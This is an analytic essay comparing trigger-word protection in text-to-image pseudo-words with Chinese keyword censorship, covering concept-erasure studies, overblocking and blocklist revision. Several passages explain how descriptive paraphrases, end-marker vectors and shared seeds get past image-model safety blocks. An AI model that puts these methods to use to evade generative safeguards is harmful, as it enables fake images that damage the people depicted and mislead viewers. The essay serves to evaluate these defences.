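For harmful content, long descriptions worked almost as well after erasure as before. MACE scored 65.5% on these prompts, only slightly better than the unmodified model's 60.6%. The small cuts are uncertain because the classifiers make mistakes and the category covers several kinds of content, including sexual pictures and hate. ESD did best on the long descriptions, cutting harmful content by about 26%.

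Descriptions worked poorly for celebrities. The unmodified model drew the right person in about 90% of pictures when the prompt gave the name, but in 4% with a short description and 7.5% with a long one. Descriptions of art styles and logos also failed most of the time. These results support Wu and colleagues' argument in cases where a thing's exact appearance is hard to put into words.

But a user with a pseudo-word needs to describe only the scene, because S* supplies the person or building. Fires and prison cells are common things with recognisable parts, so they are probably closer to the objects in this test than to the celebrities.

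Other studies show that an erased concept can also return when a prompt uses a narrower term or mentions something closely associated with the concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that models could still draw a laptop after researchers had erased "electronic". *Erasing with Precision* (2025) describes a model that had lost Van Gogh's style but produced it again when the prompt mentioned one of his best-known subjects. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often either kind of rewording works.

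Tests that use only short synonyms can miss the problem. Wei and colleagues make this criticism of EraseBench, the test set in *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025), which relies on synonyms a few words long. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses pictures of the concept as well as text, so that erasure depends less on particular wording.

*TRCE* (2025) helps explain why removing a keyword is not enough. Stable Diffusion adds end markers after the user's words, and the text encoder turns both into vectors. The end-marker vectors carry information about the whole prompt and contribute most to the picture. When the researchers blocked the influence of these vectors for a prompt that implied nudity without naming it, the model drew a clothed person. Letting just one or two of the vectors through brought the nudity back.

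### What erasure can tell us about triggers

The rates in the table cannot be applied directly to Wu and colleagues' method, because erasure differs too much from trigger-word blocking. An erased model has to stop drawing a concept everywhere without damaging pictures of similar things. A trigger only has to work beside one pseudo-word, and it succeeds if either the scene or the subject is missing. A long description could also crowd out the subject, so the user would get a picture of a fire without Intempo in it.

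A description with no word similar to "on fire" might also set off the teapot if it gives the end markers much the same vectors as that phrase does. Wu and colleagues did not examine which vectors the trigger depends on, so it is hard to say how likely this is.

Erasure is meant to weaken the model's ability to draw the concept, whereas trigger-word blocking leaves that ability intact. A description that does not set off the trigger can therefore use everything the model has learned about fire, as it could with an ordinary pseudo-word.

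The erasure results make it likely that trigger-word blocking is weakest against descriptions, but they cannot show how weak. Wei and colleagues tested old models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which are a good match for existing pseudo-words. Descriptions would probably be more effective with newer image generators that follow long prompts better.

### An experiment that would decide it

To test the argument properly, researchers would need to ask people to paraphrase a scene without knowing which words the creator had listed. They could show the writers a picture of the scene instead of naming it, so that the instructions did not suggest any words. Each writer would produce a synonym, a short description and a long description. Most of the scenes could be harmless, such as a building in snow, because a creator can make any word a trigger.

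The researchers would train two pseudo-words for each subject from the same photographs, one ordinary and one protected. The protected version should have a full list of synonyms, since testing it with only one listed word would be unfair to the method. They would then run every paraphrase with both pseudo-words, from the same random noise, so that the trigger was the main difference between each pair of pictures.

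Judges who did not know which pseudo-word had produced a picture would say whether it showed the subject and, separately, whether it showed the scene. A paraphrase would count as getting round the block only if the picture showed both. The separate answers would also show whether a failed attempt was missing the subject or the scene.

Three invented results show why the baseline matters. The percentages are shares of pictures that show both the subject and the scene.

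| Ordinary pseudo-word | Protected pseudo-word | Cut | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 95% | The trigger covers this wording |
| 4% | 3% | 25% | The wording is too weak to be much use |
| 60% | 45% | 25% | The wording gets round the block |

The protected pseudo-word would score 97% on protection in both of the first two rows, but for different reasons. If Wu and colleagues' argument is right, paraphrases will fall into these two rows. A substantial number in the third row would refute the argument.

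The number of paraphrases would matter more than the number of pictures, because pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If 100 people each wrote one description and none got past the block, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such descriptions would get past it. They could then let a second group of writers see the pictures and revise their wording, as real users can.

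## What blocking too much costs

In 2007, a search for the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia could make China's border equipment break the connection. The state's Chinese name ends in 法伦 (*fǎlún*), which imitates the "-falen" in *Westfalen* and is pronounced the same as 法轮, the "Falun" in Falun Gong.

For *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) sent terms from the Chinese Wikipedia to a search site in China and noted which ones broke the connection. One of these terms ended in 法伦, which they transcribe as "falen", and those two characters alone also broke the connection. They think the censors probably listed 法伦 to catch people respelling Falun Gong with characters of the same sound. An entry like this catches that respelling, but it also blocks every harmless text containing those two characters.

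### Accidental matches at the border

In the same tests, the equipment also accidentally blocked the names of the Italian poet Ludovico Ariosto and the French seaside town of Deauville, probably because the Chinese spelling of each contains 多维, the name of a news site on the list. Most foreign names are spelled by sound in Chinese, so they can easily contain a listed string.

Accidents also happen where two ordinary words meet, because Chinese puts no spaces between them. The equipment blocked an international federation of geological sciences and several phrases about peasant movements. Two shorter strings from Crandall and colleagues' results are the likely cause:

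```
科学 + 联合会   science + federation   contains 学联, "student federation"
农民 + 运动     peasant + movement     contains 民运, "democracy movement"
```

One of the blocked phrases was the title of Mao Zedong's 1927 report on the peasant movement in Hunan, a classic of the Chinese Communist Party.

The researchers took most of the terms in these tests from lists they had built around sensitive topics. For comparison, they also sent 2,500 terms picked at random from a set of 942,033. The equipment blocked four of these, apparently by accident: Ariosto, a medieval prince called Vladimir Vsevolodovich, a road in Tokyo and a phrase about the peasant movement. At that rate, it would have blocked about 1,500 terms in the full set, although four hits are too few for a firm estimate.

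A false match also cost the user more than one page, because it set off the same 90-second penalty as a real one.

### Listing every homophone on Weibo

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated the burden on Weibo of treating every keyword the way the border list treated Falun Gong. The program from their 2015 posting experiment generated 8,400 homophones for 422 keywords, or about 20 each. They counted how many of 11.7 million posts from Weibo's public timeline contained these homophones, then scaled the result up to the roughly 100 million posts Weibo received each day.

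```
matches per keyword in the sample                      5,510
matches per keyword per day   5,510 × 100 / 11.7     ≈ 47,000
matches for all keywords      47,000 × 422           ≈ 19.8 million
share of daily posts          19.8 / 100             ≈ 20%
reading time per keyword      47,000 / 50 per minute ≈ 940 minutes
```

If Weibo blocked every match, it would block nearly 20 million harmless posts a day. If people checked the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each keyword would take more than 15 hours of work a day. All 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours, or some 830 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At the pace of the search-engine reviewer who described handling 10,000 items a day, Weibo would need about 2,000 people to counter this one trick.

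The estimate assumes that the program would have enough users for Weibo to respond to it. It also treats every match in the sample as harmless, and the 422 keywords are the researchers' guesses at what was on Weibo's list. The real list may have been much longer. On the other hand, Weibo might not need a person to read every match, since software could first filter out posts whose other words have nothing to do with politics. Today's language models would probably do this much better than anything Weibo had in 2015.

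Multiplying by 422 also counts a post twice if it matches two keywords. If matches were spread over posts at random, correcting for this would lower the share only from 20% to about 18%. But matches are probably concentrated in long posts, so the correction could be larger.

A different problem makes the estimate too low. According to the paper's pseudocode, the researchers counted the posts that matched any homophone of a keyword, then divided by the number of homophones. The 47,000 figure is therefore for one average homophone, although the paper presents the 20% as the share of posts lost if a censor listed them all. Since the program chooses at random among 20 homophones, a censor would have to list all 20 to stop it. That would produce about 940,000 matches per keyword per day, and nearly 400 million for all 422 keywords, which is four times the number of posts. Many posts would match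 several keywords, so the share Weibo would lose can't be calculated from these totals, but it would probably be far more than 20%.

### Narrower rules

A keyword combination blocks fewer harmless texts than a single keyword because a harmless text has to contain every part of the combination by accident. If the border list had required 功 (*gong*) as well as 法伦, it would still have caught 法伦功, a respelling of Falun Gong, but would have let through a search for North Rhine-Westphalia.

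The Weibo figures give a rough idea of the saving. Blocking all 20 homophones of one keyword would catch about 0.94% of posts. Suppose a rule also requires one of the 20 homophones of a second keyword, and the two turn up independently:

```
0.0094 × 0.0094 × 100 million ≈ 8,800 posts a day
```

One person could check the posts that match both keywords in about three hours, compared with more than 300 hours for the 940,000 posts that match the first. In practice, the rule would save less time than this because related words tend to appear together. It would also miss any post that mentioned only one of the two keywords.

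In 2007, Crandall and colleagues planned to look for rules of this kind at the border. Their example was "Falun AND (Gong OR Dafa) AND NOT Cult". The "NOT Cult" part would spare articles that condemn Falun Gong as a cult, as the government does. The "search" condition that Rambert and colleagues later found is a simple rule of this kind.

In their tests, published in 2021, the border equipment also broke 1–3% of harmless connections. This later measure of overblocking cannot be compared directly with the four random terms out of 2,500, because a connection can break for reasons unrelated to a list's wording. Narrower rules would presumably not prevent such errors.

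### Running out of room in a pseudo-word

A platform can add a ten-thousandth word to its blocklist without affecting the other 9,999. In a pseudo-word, all the triggers share one vector of 768 to 1,280 numbers, depending on the model, and those same numbers also have to produce the subject.

When Wu and colleagues blocked three groups of words, each with its own target image, some of the resulting pictures showed an alarm clock or an elephant statue in the shape of a red teapot. A single vector could not reproduce all the images, so training produced something like an average of them. A misshapen teapot blocks a picture as well as a perfect one, but Intempo has to share the same vector.

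To measure the effect of a longer list, Wu and colleagues trained pseudo-words for Latent Diffusion with two to eight groups of 8–15 synonyms, giving each pseudo-word one, two or three vectors. As they added groups, pictures from harmless prompts looked less like the subject and followed the prompt less closely. Three vectors produced a better likeness than one, but the number of vectors made little difference to how closely the pictures followed the prompt. They recommend using more vectors for a long list. This should help a user who wants a recognisable Intempo more than one who wants Intempo as a pencil sketch or a T-shirt design.

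Longer lists also need more training. Choosing one trigger at random for each example avoids the 5.5-fold slowdown that ten words otherwise cause, but each word then gets fewer training examples. In a run with 50,000 trigger examples, each word would get about 5,000 if the list had ten words and about 420 if it had 120. The creator also has to find settings that suit the list, and Wu and colleagues warn that a thorough search takes a lot of computation when the list is long.

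### Words that nobody listed

A pseudo-word can also block words that its creator never listed. This happened when Wu and colleagues varied the captions for the trigger examples too much.

A long list of triggers has a similar effect, because each trigger is one more wording paired with a target image in training. A creator who adds words to stop a determined user may also spoil more pictures for honest users.

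Wu and colleagues admit that their method over-censors and blame this for a drop in the quality of harmless pictures. They focused on unwanted pictures that get through, which they consider the greater threat. The table shows how closely pictures from harmless prompts resembled the real subject, with 1 as the highest score.

| Scenario | Latent Diffusion, ordinary → protected | Stable Diffusion, ordinary → protected |
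|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| Sexual material | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Illegal activity | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Shocking content | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.82 → 0.81 |

On Latent Diffusion, the scores fell a little in all four scenarios. On Stable Diffusion, only the drop for sexual material stood out, and one score rose. An ordinary user might not notice differences this small.

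But these averages probably miss the worst of the overblocking. The harmless prompts that Wu and colleagues illustrate ask for the subject in snow, wearing sunglasses or on a T-shirt, which have little to do with fire, nudity or prison. Users are most likely to have trouble when they want something harmless that is close in meaning to a trigger, such as Intempo at sunset or with fireworks behind it. In the synonym test, the closest unlisted words were blocked almost as reliably as listed ones. The word "fire" alone was enough when the listed phrase was "on fire", so a prompt for Intempo with a fire engine outside might well produce a teapot.

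In principle, a trained trigger could handle such cases better than a string match. A keyword list that contains "fire" matches both "on fire" and "fire engine". By contrast, Stable Diffusion's text encoder adjusts each vector according to the words before it, so "engine" gets a different vector after "fire" than on its own, and the end markers reflect the whole phrase. However, the training examples do not include harmless uses of "fire" alongside the pseudo-word, so the pseudo-word is not trained to respond differently to them. A creator could generate pictures of Intempo with fire engines, using an ordinary pseudo-word, and add them to the training set, but these pictures would take up some of the vector's limited capacity, leaving less for everything else.

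The protection success rate does not measure overblocking. A pseudo-word that produced a teapot for every prompt would score 100%. Researchers could adapt Crandall and colleagues' test with random terms by putting 2,500 random words beside S*, one at a time, and counting how many produce a teapot. Wu and colleagues do not report such a count.

### Damage from erasing a concept

Researchers who erase concepts from image models have measured overblocking more directly, because they want the rest of the model to keep working. In one test from *Erasing More Than Intended*, the concept to erase was "cat". The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the thing named in the prompt.

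| Method | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 69% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 75% | 94% | 42% | 100% |
| Receler | 5% | 12% | 27% | 15% | 100% |

Receler erased cats most thoroughly, but it also erased most of the lynxes, tigers and panthers. UCE erased fewer panthers, but nearly half of its pictures for "cat" still showed a cat. The trade-off is not strict, since ESD removed most of the cats and left nearly all the tigers. None of the methods affected houses.

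*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports a larger test of six erasure methods, with prompts that combined everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. Before erasure, the model drew the things it was supposed to keep about 92% of the time. Afterwards the rate fell to 53–68%, depending on the method and the automatic checker. The drop was largest for concepts close to the erased one. For example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair. Sometimes a property of the erased object moved to something else in the picture, so a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird.

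Erasing a concept can also make a model worse at drawing things that often appear with it. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models with "nudity" erased often failed to draw a person at all, even when the prompt was just "a person". Models with Van Gogh's style erased had trouble drawing stars. The researchers suggest that CLIP encodes concepts that occur together in overlapping regions of its vector space.

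They also point out that the usual scores, which measure overall picture quality and similarity to the prompt, don't show whether a particular harmless thing is still there. Wu and colleagues rely on similarity scores for their harmless prompts, so they could miss the same kind of loss. If a creator blocks "naked" for someone's portrait, beach scenes might suffer because nudity and beaches often appear together in photographs, though nobody seems to have tested this.

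When researchers erase many concepts at once, erasing slightly more can greatly reduce accuracy on the concepts they want to keep. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), the full method left accuracy at 5.8% on the erased concepts and 72.9% on the rest of the same domain. A stripped-down version lowered accuracy on the erased concepts to 4.4%, but accuracy on the rest fell to 60.5%. In *eval-unlearn* (2026), Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues tested twelve methods for erasing nudity under the same conditions and also found marked trade-offs between erasure and picture quality.

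Newer methods try to change only what distinguishes the unwanted concept from its neighbours. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts its edits to directions at right angles to the vectors of the concepts it aims to keep. If "tiger" were the vector (1, 0) and "cat" were (0.8, 0.6), an edit that targets "cat" but leaves "tiger" alone could respond only to the second number, 0.6, which is the part of "cat" that "tiger" does not share. The more two concepts overlap, the smaller this part is. The method cut harmful content by 80%, with some loss of picture quality.

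*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports a much cleaner result for cartoon characters. The researchers used FID, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ; a lower score means they are more alike. After an older method, MACE, erased Snoopy, the score for pictures of Mickey Mouse was 118. It was 5.7 with a newer method, AdaVD, and 4.4 with the researchers' own. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, however, their method removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did.

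These two newer methods work while the model is generating a picture, so whoever runs the model has to switch them on, and the creator of a pseudo-word cannot rely on that. But a trigger can also do less collateral damage, because it acts only when S* is in the prompt. A user who cannot get a sunset over Intempo can still get one over any other building the model can generate.

### Who bears the loss

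When a national or platform blocklist blocks too much, it affects everyone who writes or does business on that network. Crandall and colleagues were surprised to find "conversion rate", a term marketers use every day, on the border list. They argue that governments prefer keyword filtering to cruder methods partly because blocking whole sites has a higher economic cost and angers the public more. The Chinese government seems to have felt some of that pressure. In late 2006 it restored access to the Chinese Wikipedia after complaints, but restricted it again about a month later.

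A Chinese company has a stronger reason to avoid missing banned material than to avoid blocking harmless posts, because the authorities can punish it for missing too much, while a wrongly blocked post usually loses it only some goodwill. Users can move to a rival app, but the rival has to censor too, and the border equipment blocks many foreign alternatives. Users therefore bear much of the harm from overblocking.

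The creator of a pseudo-word has the opposite incentive. If the file turns fire engines into teapots or makes Intempo hard to recognise, people will download something else, and a creator who sells files will lose income. If the list is too short, the harm from a fake photograph falls mainly on whoever believes it or appears in it. A creator who cares only about downloads will therefore keep the list short or omit it. Someone who publishes a pseudo-word of their own face might accept worse pictures in return for a longer list, because they would suffer from the fakes themselves.

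How much overblocking users will tolerate also depends on whether they can use another file instead. For a famous building, someone else has probably published an unprotected pseudo-word, or could train one from five photographs. People who want a picture of the building burning would then use the unprotected file, and overblocking in the protected one would affect almost only users who didn't want such a picture.

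## Revising a list after people have found a way round it

Longer lists do some harm to honest users, but censors keep adding to them because new subjects appear in the news and users find new ways to write about old ones. A Chinese platform can keep updating its list for as long as it runs the filter, but the creator of a pseudo-word cannot update the blocked words in a copy that someone has already downloaded.

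### Turnover at the border

Rambert and colleagues retested 451 border-list terms from 2014 about six years later. The 78 that were still blocked concern subjects that stay sensitive from year to year, such as the Tiananmen massacre and software for getting round censorship. The equipment had meanwhile begun to block terms from the news. It blocked "Coronavirus", "Epidemic" and "Remdesivir", a drug that doctors tried against Covid-19, but only in requests that entered China from abroad. The censors also seem to have chosen two phrases, "wave of business failures" and "continued downturn", to block particular articles about the pandemic's economic effects.

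Rambert and colleagues also repeated their tests every week for a month. They saw a median of 440 additions and 680 removals a week, on a list of about 1,200 terms. At those rates, the list would be empty in about five weeks. The count depended heavily on where they measured from. They recorded only one or two changes in the whole month from a computer in Guangzhou, but almost 1,000 a week from one in Pittsburgh. Much of the apparent turnover was therefore probably due to equipment that worked on one route and failed on another. The comparison over six years is more reliable, but it mostly shows censors responding to the news rather than to evasion.

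### Before and after an anniversary

In June 2013, Citizen Lab took 4,256 keywords from the lists of two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, and searched for each one on Weibo. Weibo blocked 783 of them on 6 June, two days after the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and 707 on 29 June.

Many of these keywords contain one another, so a single change can affect several. After Citizen Lab removed the duplicates, it found that Weibo had unblocked 54 terms and blocked two new ones. At least 29 of the 54, and probably 38, related to the Tiananmen massacre. They included "tank", the name of the avenue in front of Tiananmen Square, and even 六四 ("June Fourth"). Weibo still blocked 44 other terms on the subject.

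Unblocking a term did not always make its results easy to find. Even for 恶党 ("evil party"), which Weibo never blocked, the number of reported results fell from 861,904 to 852 between the two tests. Users could bring back the rest by clicking a link at the bottom of the page or typing a space between the two characters. Citizen Lab found 28 keywords whose results dropped by more than 90% and had not recovered by early July. A platform can thus change how it treats a word without changing its blocklist.

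### Listing the disguises

The terms that Weibo blocked on 6 June and had unblocked by 29 June include many disguises for the date of the massacre.

| Blocked search | How it refers to 4 June 1989 |
|---|---|
| 榴嗣 | Sounds like 六四, "six-four" |
| 陆肆 | Other characters for the numbers six and four |
| 六\*四, 六+四, 六=四 | A symbol separates the two characters |
| VIIV | Roman numerals for six and four |
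| 5月三十五 | "May 35" |
| 八平方纪念 | "Eight squared memorial", since 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 6月的第4天 | "The fourth day of June" |

The blocklists include homophones, altered spellings, allusions and plain descriptions. The censors had to list many of them one at a time, with separate entries for the asterisk, the plus sign and the equals sign. The chat programs' lists dated from December 2012 or earlier, so the test would have missed any disguise that users invented for the 2013 anniversary. Some entries were quite obscure. For example, Rambert and colleagues mention that Sina UC blocked the Russian for "Eight-Nine-Six-Four".

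Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn* (2015), found the same thing with leaders' names. They extracted 17,547 different keywords from four video apps used mostly to broadcast karaoke. The keywords included 习尽平, which replaces the middle character of Xi Jinping's name with one that sounds the same, and "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname from a photograph of Xi ordering lunch at a bun shop.

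The researchers also checked three of the apps for new lists every hour until 17 May 2015. The fourth, GuaGua, did not download updates.

| List | Checks began | Updates by 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| YY, main list | 7 February | 21 |
| YY, shorter list | 7 February | 3 |
| 9158, chat list | 24 February | 8 |
| Sina Show | 11 March | 0 |
| GuaGua | – | No way to update |

YY, the largest of the four, changed its main list about every five days, mostly in response to online scams. Political updates could be slower. Prosecutors charged Zhou Yongkang with corruption on 3 April, but 9158 did not add his name until 6 May. Entries could also be short-lived. YY added the names of some Chinese Christian songs on 23 April, perhaps because of a controversy over church demolitions, and removed them a week later.

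YY also collected information that could help it revise its blocklists. When a message matched an entry on either of its two lists of banned words, the app sent the company the keyword, the full message and the sender's and recipient's ID numbers. These reports showed YY which messages its entries were catching. A team that watched the platform around the clock could look for messages that got through.

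GuaGua is the closest Chinese parallel to a pseudo-word. Its 58 keywords were built into the program, and all but one came from a list used in about 2004 by an earlier chat program that GuaGua's founders had worked on. But even GuaGua could release a new version of its app, and one of the founders said that more than 100 people managed its content.

Citizen Lab kept collecting lists from the other three apps until October 2016 and reached a total of 19,464 keywords, according to the Open Technology Fund, which had supported some of the researchers. New keywords often appeared in response to sensitive events.

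### Checking the sound

Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, give an example of a pun that users lost. For a while people wrote 正腐 ("totally rotten") for 政府 ("government"), since both sound like *zhengfu*, but then censors banned the pun as well. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent had begun to check for homophones in general. Batke and Edelson do not explain how the checks work, but a simple version would convert characters to sounds before comparing them:

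```
listed = sound("政府")          # "zheng fu"
if listed in sound(message):
    flag(message)
```

One entry of this kind covers every spelling that Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' program could generate for "government", so picking a new spelling at random each time no longer helps. The entry also flags 征服 ("conquer"), so the company would need a second check to avoid removing many harmless posts.

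Batke and Edelson conclude that these checks largely stopped homophones from getting round censorship, but they give no error rates. The problem seems to have persisted, since Weibo announced a crackdown in July 2022 on homophones, variant characters and other "misspelled words" that spread harmful information. The linguistics blog Language Log discusses the notice in *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*.

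The government followed in October 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Education announced a campaign against distorted sounds, forms and meanings of words, invented jargon and the "abuse" of obscure expressions. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the announcement, which presents the campaign as a way to protect children. The campaign concentrated on the most visible parts of platforms, such as trending lists and home pages. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* reported that the targets included young people's slang and homophones used as code. Many commenters on Weibo blamed the censors and the big platforms, according to China Digital Times.

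A platform can look for distorted sounds and forms with software like the check above. An "obscure expression" is harder to define, and the announcement contains no guidance on how to recognise one.

### Judging the meaning

Some later campaigns have targets that no word list could cover. In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign against content that spreads pessimism or provokes hostility. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) gives complaints about childhood trauma and mockery of "bizarre bosses" as examples. MLex's *China launches one-month digital clean-up ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that covered arguments against marriage and having children. People can make such arguments in ordinary words, so a person or a program has to judge what a post means.

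A platform can train a classifier on posts that reviewers have removed and posts that they have left up. The classifier gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, and the platform might remove everything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer. The classifier can catch a pun it has never seen if the rest of the post resembles earlier banned ones. But it also goes out of date, because its training examples do not cover news that broke after they were collected.

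A large language model could be easier to revise than a keyword list. The platform could describe the newly banned subject in a paragraph of instructions instead of adding twenty spellings of its name, and the model could apply those instructions to wordings that nobody had listed.

Batke and Edelson's clearest evidence of language-model censorship concerns chatbots. They cite researchers who called the May 2025 update of one DeepSeek model the company's most strictly controlled so far. Another DeepSeek chatbot sometimes answers a sensitive question, then deletes the answer seconds later and suggests a different topic. The separate check on chatbots' answers probably causes the deletion, though an outsider cannot tell whether it uses a word list, a language model or both.

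Elsewhere, the evidence often suggests that platforms match content against known examples. WeChat was inspecting images automatically by 2017, which also made it harder to hide banned text in a picture. In a filing for 2020, the streaming company Huya said its software compared images, sound and text with its databases and passed suspicious streams to human reviewers. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that Weibo, Douyin and other platforms had expanded their databases of known violations during a campaign against the misuse of AI.

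The search-engine reviewer whom Batke and Edelson quote thought that machines could handle only obvious cases. They also cite a study of job advertisements that found no sign that advances in text or image analysis had affected how many censorship workers companies hired. But the advertisements date from 2015 to 2022, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Batke and Edelson give no figures for how accurately any of these systems reads disguised Chinese, so it is unclear how much harder these systems have made evasion.

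The pressure on platforms has continued. The regulator ran more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025, about one a month, according to the official article translated in Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026). The International Campaign for Tibet reported that the regulator began another in June 2026, on account names, and that its targets included banned information embedded in them. None of the campaigns described here from 2025 and 2026 was mainly about homophones, so they do not show whether the 2024 campaign worked.

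### The same contest over a pseudo-word

Suppose the creator of the Intempo pseudo-word has listed "fire", "burning", "flames" and their synonyms. A user discovers that "S\* at night, black smoke and an orange glow in every window" produces a convincing picture of the building on fire. A Chinese platform in this position could find the wording in its users' posts, add it to the list and apply the new list to the next post, but the creator has trouble at each step.

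The creator does not see the prompt, because the user typed it into a program at home. If the picture spreads online, the creator may come across it, but would have to guess the wording and might not know whether the picture came from their own file or someone else's unprotected one. Failed attempts leave no public trace, so the creator can't learn which words people are trying.

If the creator does learn the wording, they can add "smoke" and "orange glow" to the list and retrain the pseudo-word from the original pictures. The new vector may respond differently to prompts that the old one handled well, so retraining could let through some that were previously blocked.

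Even a perfect new version protects only copies downloaded after its release. A user whose old copy can generate an image of the fire has no reason to replace it, and can pass it on to others.

A successful prompt also remains usable. The program generates a picture's starting noise from a number called a seed, so the same model, pseudo-word, prompt, seed and settings will produce practically the same picture again. A user can therefore publish the prompt, seed and settings for the burning building, and anyone with the old file can reproduce the picture.

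Disguised keywords on Weibo tend to stop working sooner when they are publicized, because censors can read the same posts as everyone else, so users have to keep inventing new ones. People who use pseudo-words in text-to-image models can discuss a working prompt openly for years, and they need only one prompt for each scene they want to fake.

People will look for gaps in both filters, but the search is easier in one respect with a pseudo-word, because the person who types the prompt also sees the picture. Chinese platforms increasingly hide their blocking, so a user may not know that a message has failed to arrive. The creator of a pseudo-word could replace the red teapot with something less conspicuous, but the user would still see that the building was not on fire.

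The Chinese record is a reasonable guide to how users will behave, but a poor guide to whether their evasions will keep working. Many Chinese evasions stop working because a company notices them and changes its filter. Once a pseudo-word has been released, only an operator that runs the image generator on its own servers can respond this way.

### What a creator can do before release

Before releasing a protected pseudo-word, a creator could ask a few testers to get round the block, add the wordings that worked to the list, and train the pseudo-word again. Several rounds of this would imitate what a platform does after release, though a few testers will not think of everything that thousands of users might try.

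The creator of a pseudo-word also needs to make fewer revisions for spelling than a censor with a Chinese keyword list. Weibo needed separate entries for 六\*四, 六+四 and 六=四, whereas a trigger for "fire" also stopped most pictures from prompts with the unlisted spellings "fyre" and "frre". Prompts that describe a blocked subject without naming it are more likely to make revisions necessary.

Wu and colleagues suggest that in future versions the creator could name a subject to block, such as sexually explicit material, and the training would cover the cluster of similar words around it. This resembles the move from keyword lists to classifiers in China, and it could leave fewer gaps at the start. But the result would be a fixed file, and any description outside the cluster would still work.

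A fixed list also cannot be updated in response to events. A creator who blocked "fire" may find after an earthquake that people are making fake photographs of the building in ruins. A platform would add "collapse" to its list.

### When the model goes out of use

The best reason to expect old gaps to matter less over time is that each pseudo-word works only with certain models. As people move to newer image generators, fewer will be able to use the old pseudo-word and the prompts that get round its block.

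This also gives the creator a chance to revise the list. Anyone who wants Intempo in a new model will need a new file, and the creator can train it with every rewording found since the last one. The creator would then update the list once per generation of models, and only if they still cared enough to, whereas YY updated its list about every five days.

The old file may remain useful for as long as people use any variant of its model. Wu and colleagues' protected pseudo-word still worked on Openjourney, a retrained variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most users may switch to newer models for better pictures, but someone who wants to fake one photograph of Intempo can keep the old model, the old file and the prompt that works.

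## Why a leaky filter can serve a state, and whether it can serve an image block

A single working prompt defeats an image model's block on a pseudo-word. China's border filtering equipment also fails by that standard, since researchers have repeatedly got banned requests past it, but the government still runs it. Researchers have offered two explanations for why such a filter might be worth having: people who know about it may censor themselves, and even a small obstacle may put most people off.

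### The panopticon argument

Crandall and colleagues argued in 2007 that the border filter works mainly through self-censorship. They compared it to a panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard can look into any cell and the prisoners never know when they are being watched. The guard doesn't need to catch every offence, because the prisoners behave as if always watched. The filter would likewise only need to break enough connections to make people avoid sensitive words. The researchers say that a user defeats a firewall by getting past it once, but would have to get past a panopticon almost every time.

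Their evidence mostly shows how much the equipment missed. They sent requests containing "FALUN" over two weeks to each of 296 web servers in China, drawn from Google's top results. The connection never broke for 84 of the servers, or about 28%, including some that hosted university and government sites.

The researchers also worked out where the filtering took place. Every packet carries a counter that each router on its route lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. They started the counter at a low number and raised it one step at a time until the forged resets came back, which showed how far into China a request had to travel to trigger them. Only 29.6% of the filtering they found was at the first router inside the country, and in one case it was 13 routers in, so the filtering was not confined to the border.

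In another test, they sent "FALUN" to Yahoo's Chinese site for 72 hours. At some times of day, more than a quarter of the requests got through, possibly because the network was busy. Sometimes the resets arrived after the page had loaded, and sometimes none arrived at all.

Someone determined to read about Falun Gong could therefore have kept trying. But Crandall and colleagues point out that the government cares at least as much about preventing demonstrations as about what people read. They trace China's first major internet crackdown, in 1999, largely to protests over disputed islands and over the bombing of a Chinese embassy. Neither protest was against the Chinese government, but people had organised them online without permission. A demonstration needs a lot of people to hear about it in time, so a filter that blocks most of the messages about it can seriously disrupt it.

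The weak point of the argument is that Crandall and colleagues tested routers and did not study users. A filter that misses a quarter of banned requests could be working as a panopticon, but it could also be overloaded. To show self-censorship, they would have needed evidence that people avoided certain words because they expected trouble.

Later evidence partly contradicts them. A panopticon works only if the prisoners know about the guard, and Chinese platforms have increasingly hidden their blocking. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose research is discussed in China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, found that only about 30% of China's internet users knew the firewall existed. She also found that censoring users made them more likely to keep posting about the same topic, the opposite of what the panopticon argument predicts.

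### Reviewers and penalties behind the lists

The argument fits platforms better, because a user who gets a post past the keyword list still has to worry about reviewers and losing the account. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues designed their homophone experiment around two studies by Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan. For the 2014 study, the three set up a social media company in China so they could ask customer service agents how censorship worked. They found that sites used keyword matching together with very large numbers of human censors. Their 2013 study found that censors mainly removed posts that encouraged collective action, whether the posts supported the government or criticised it.

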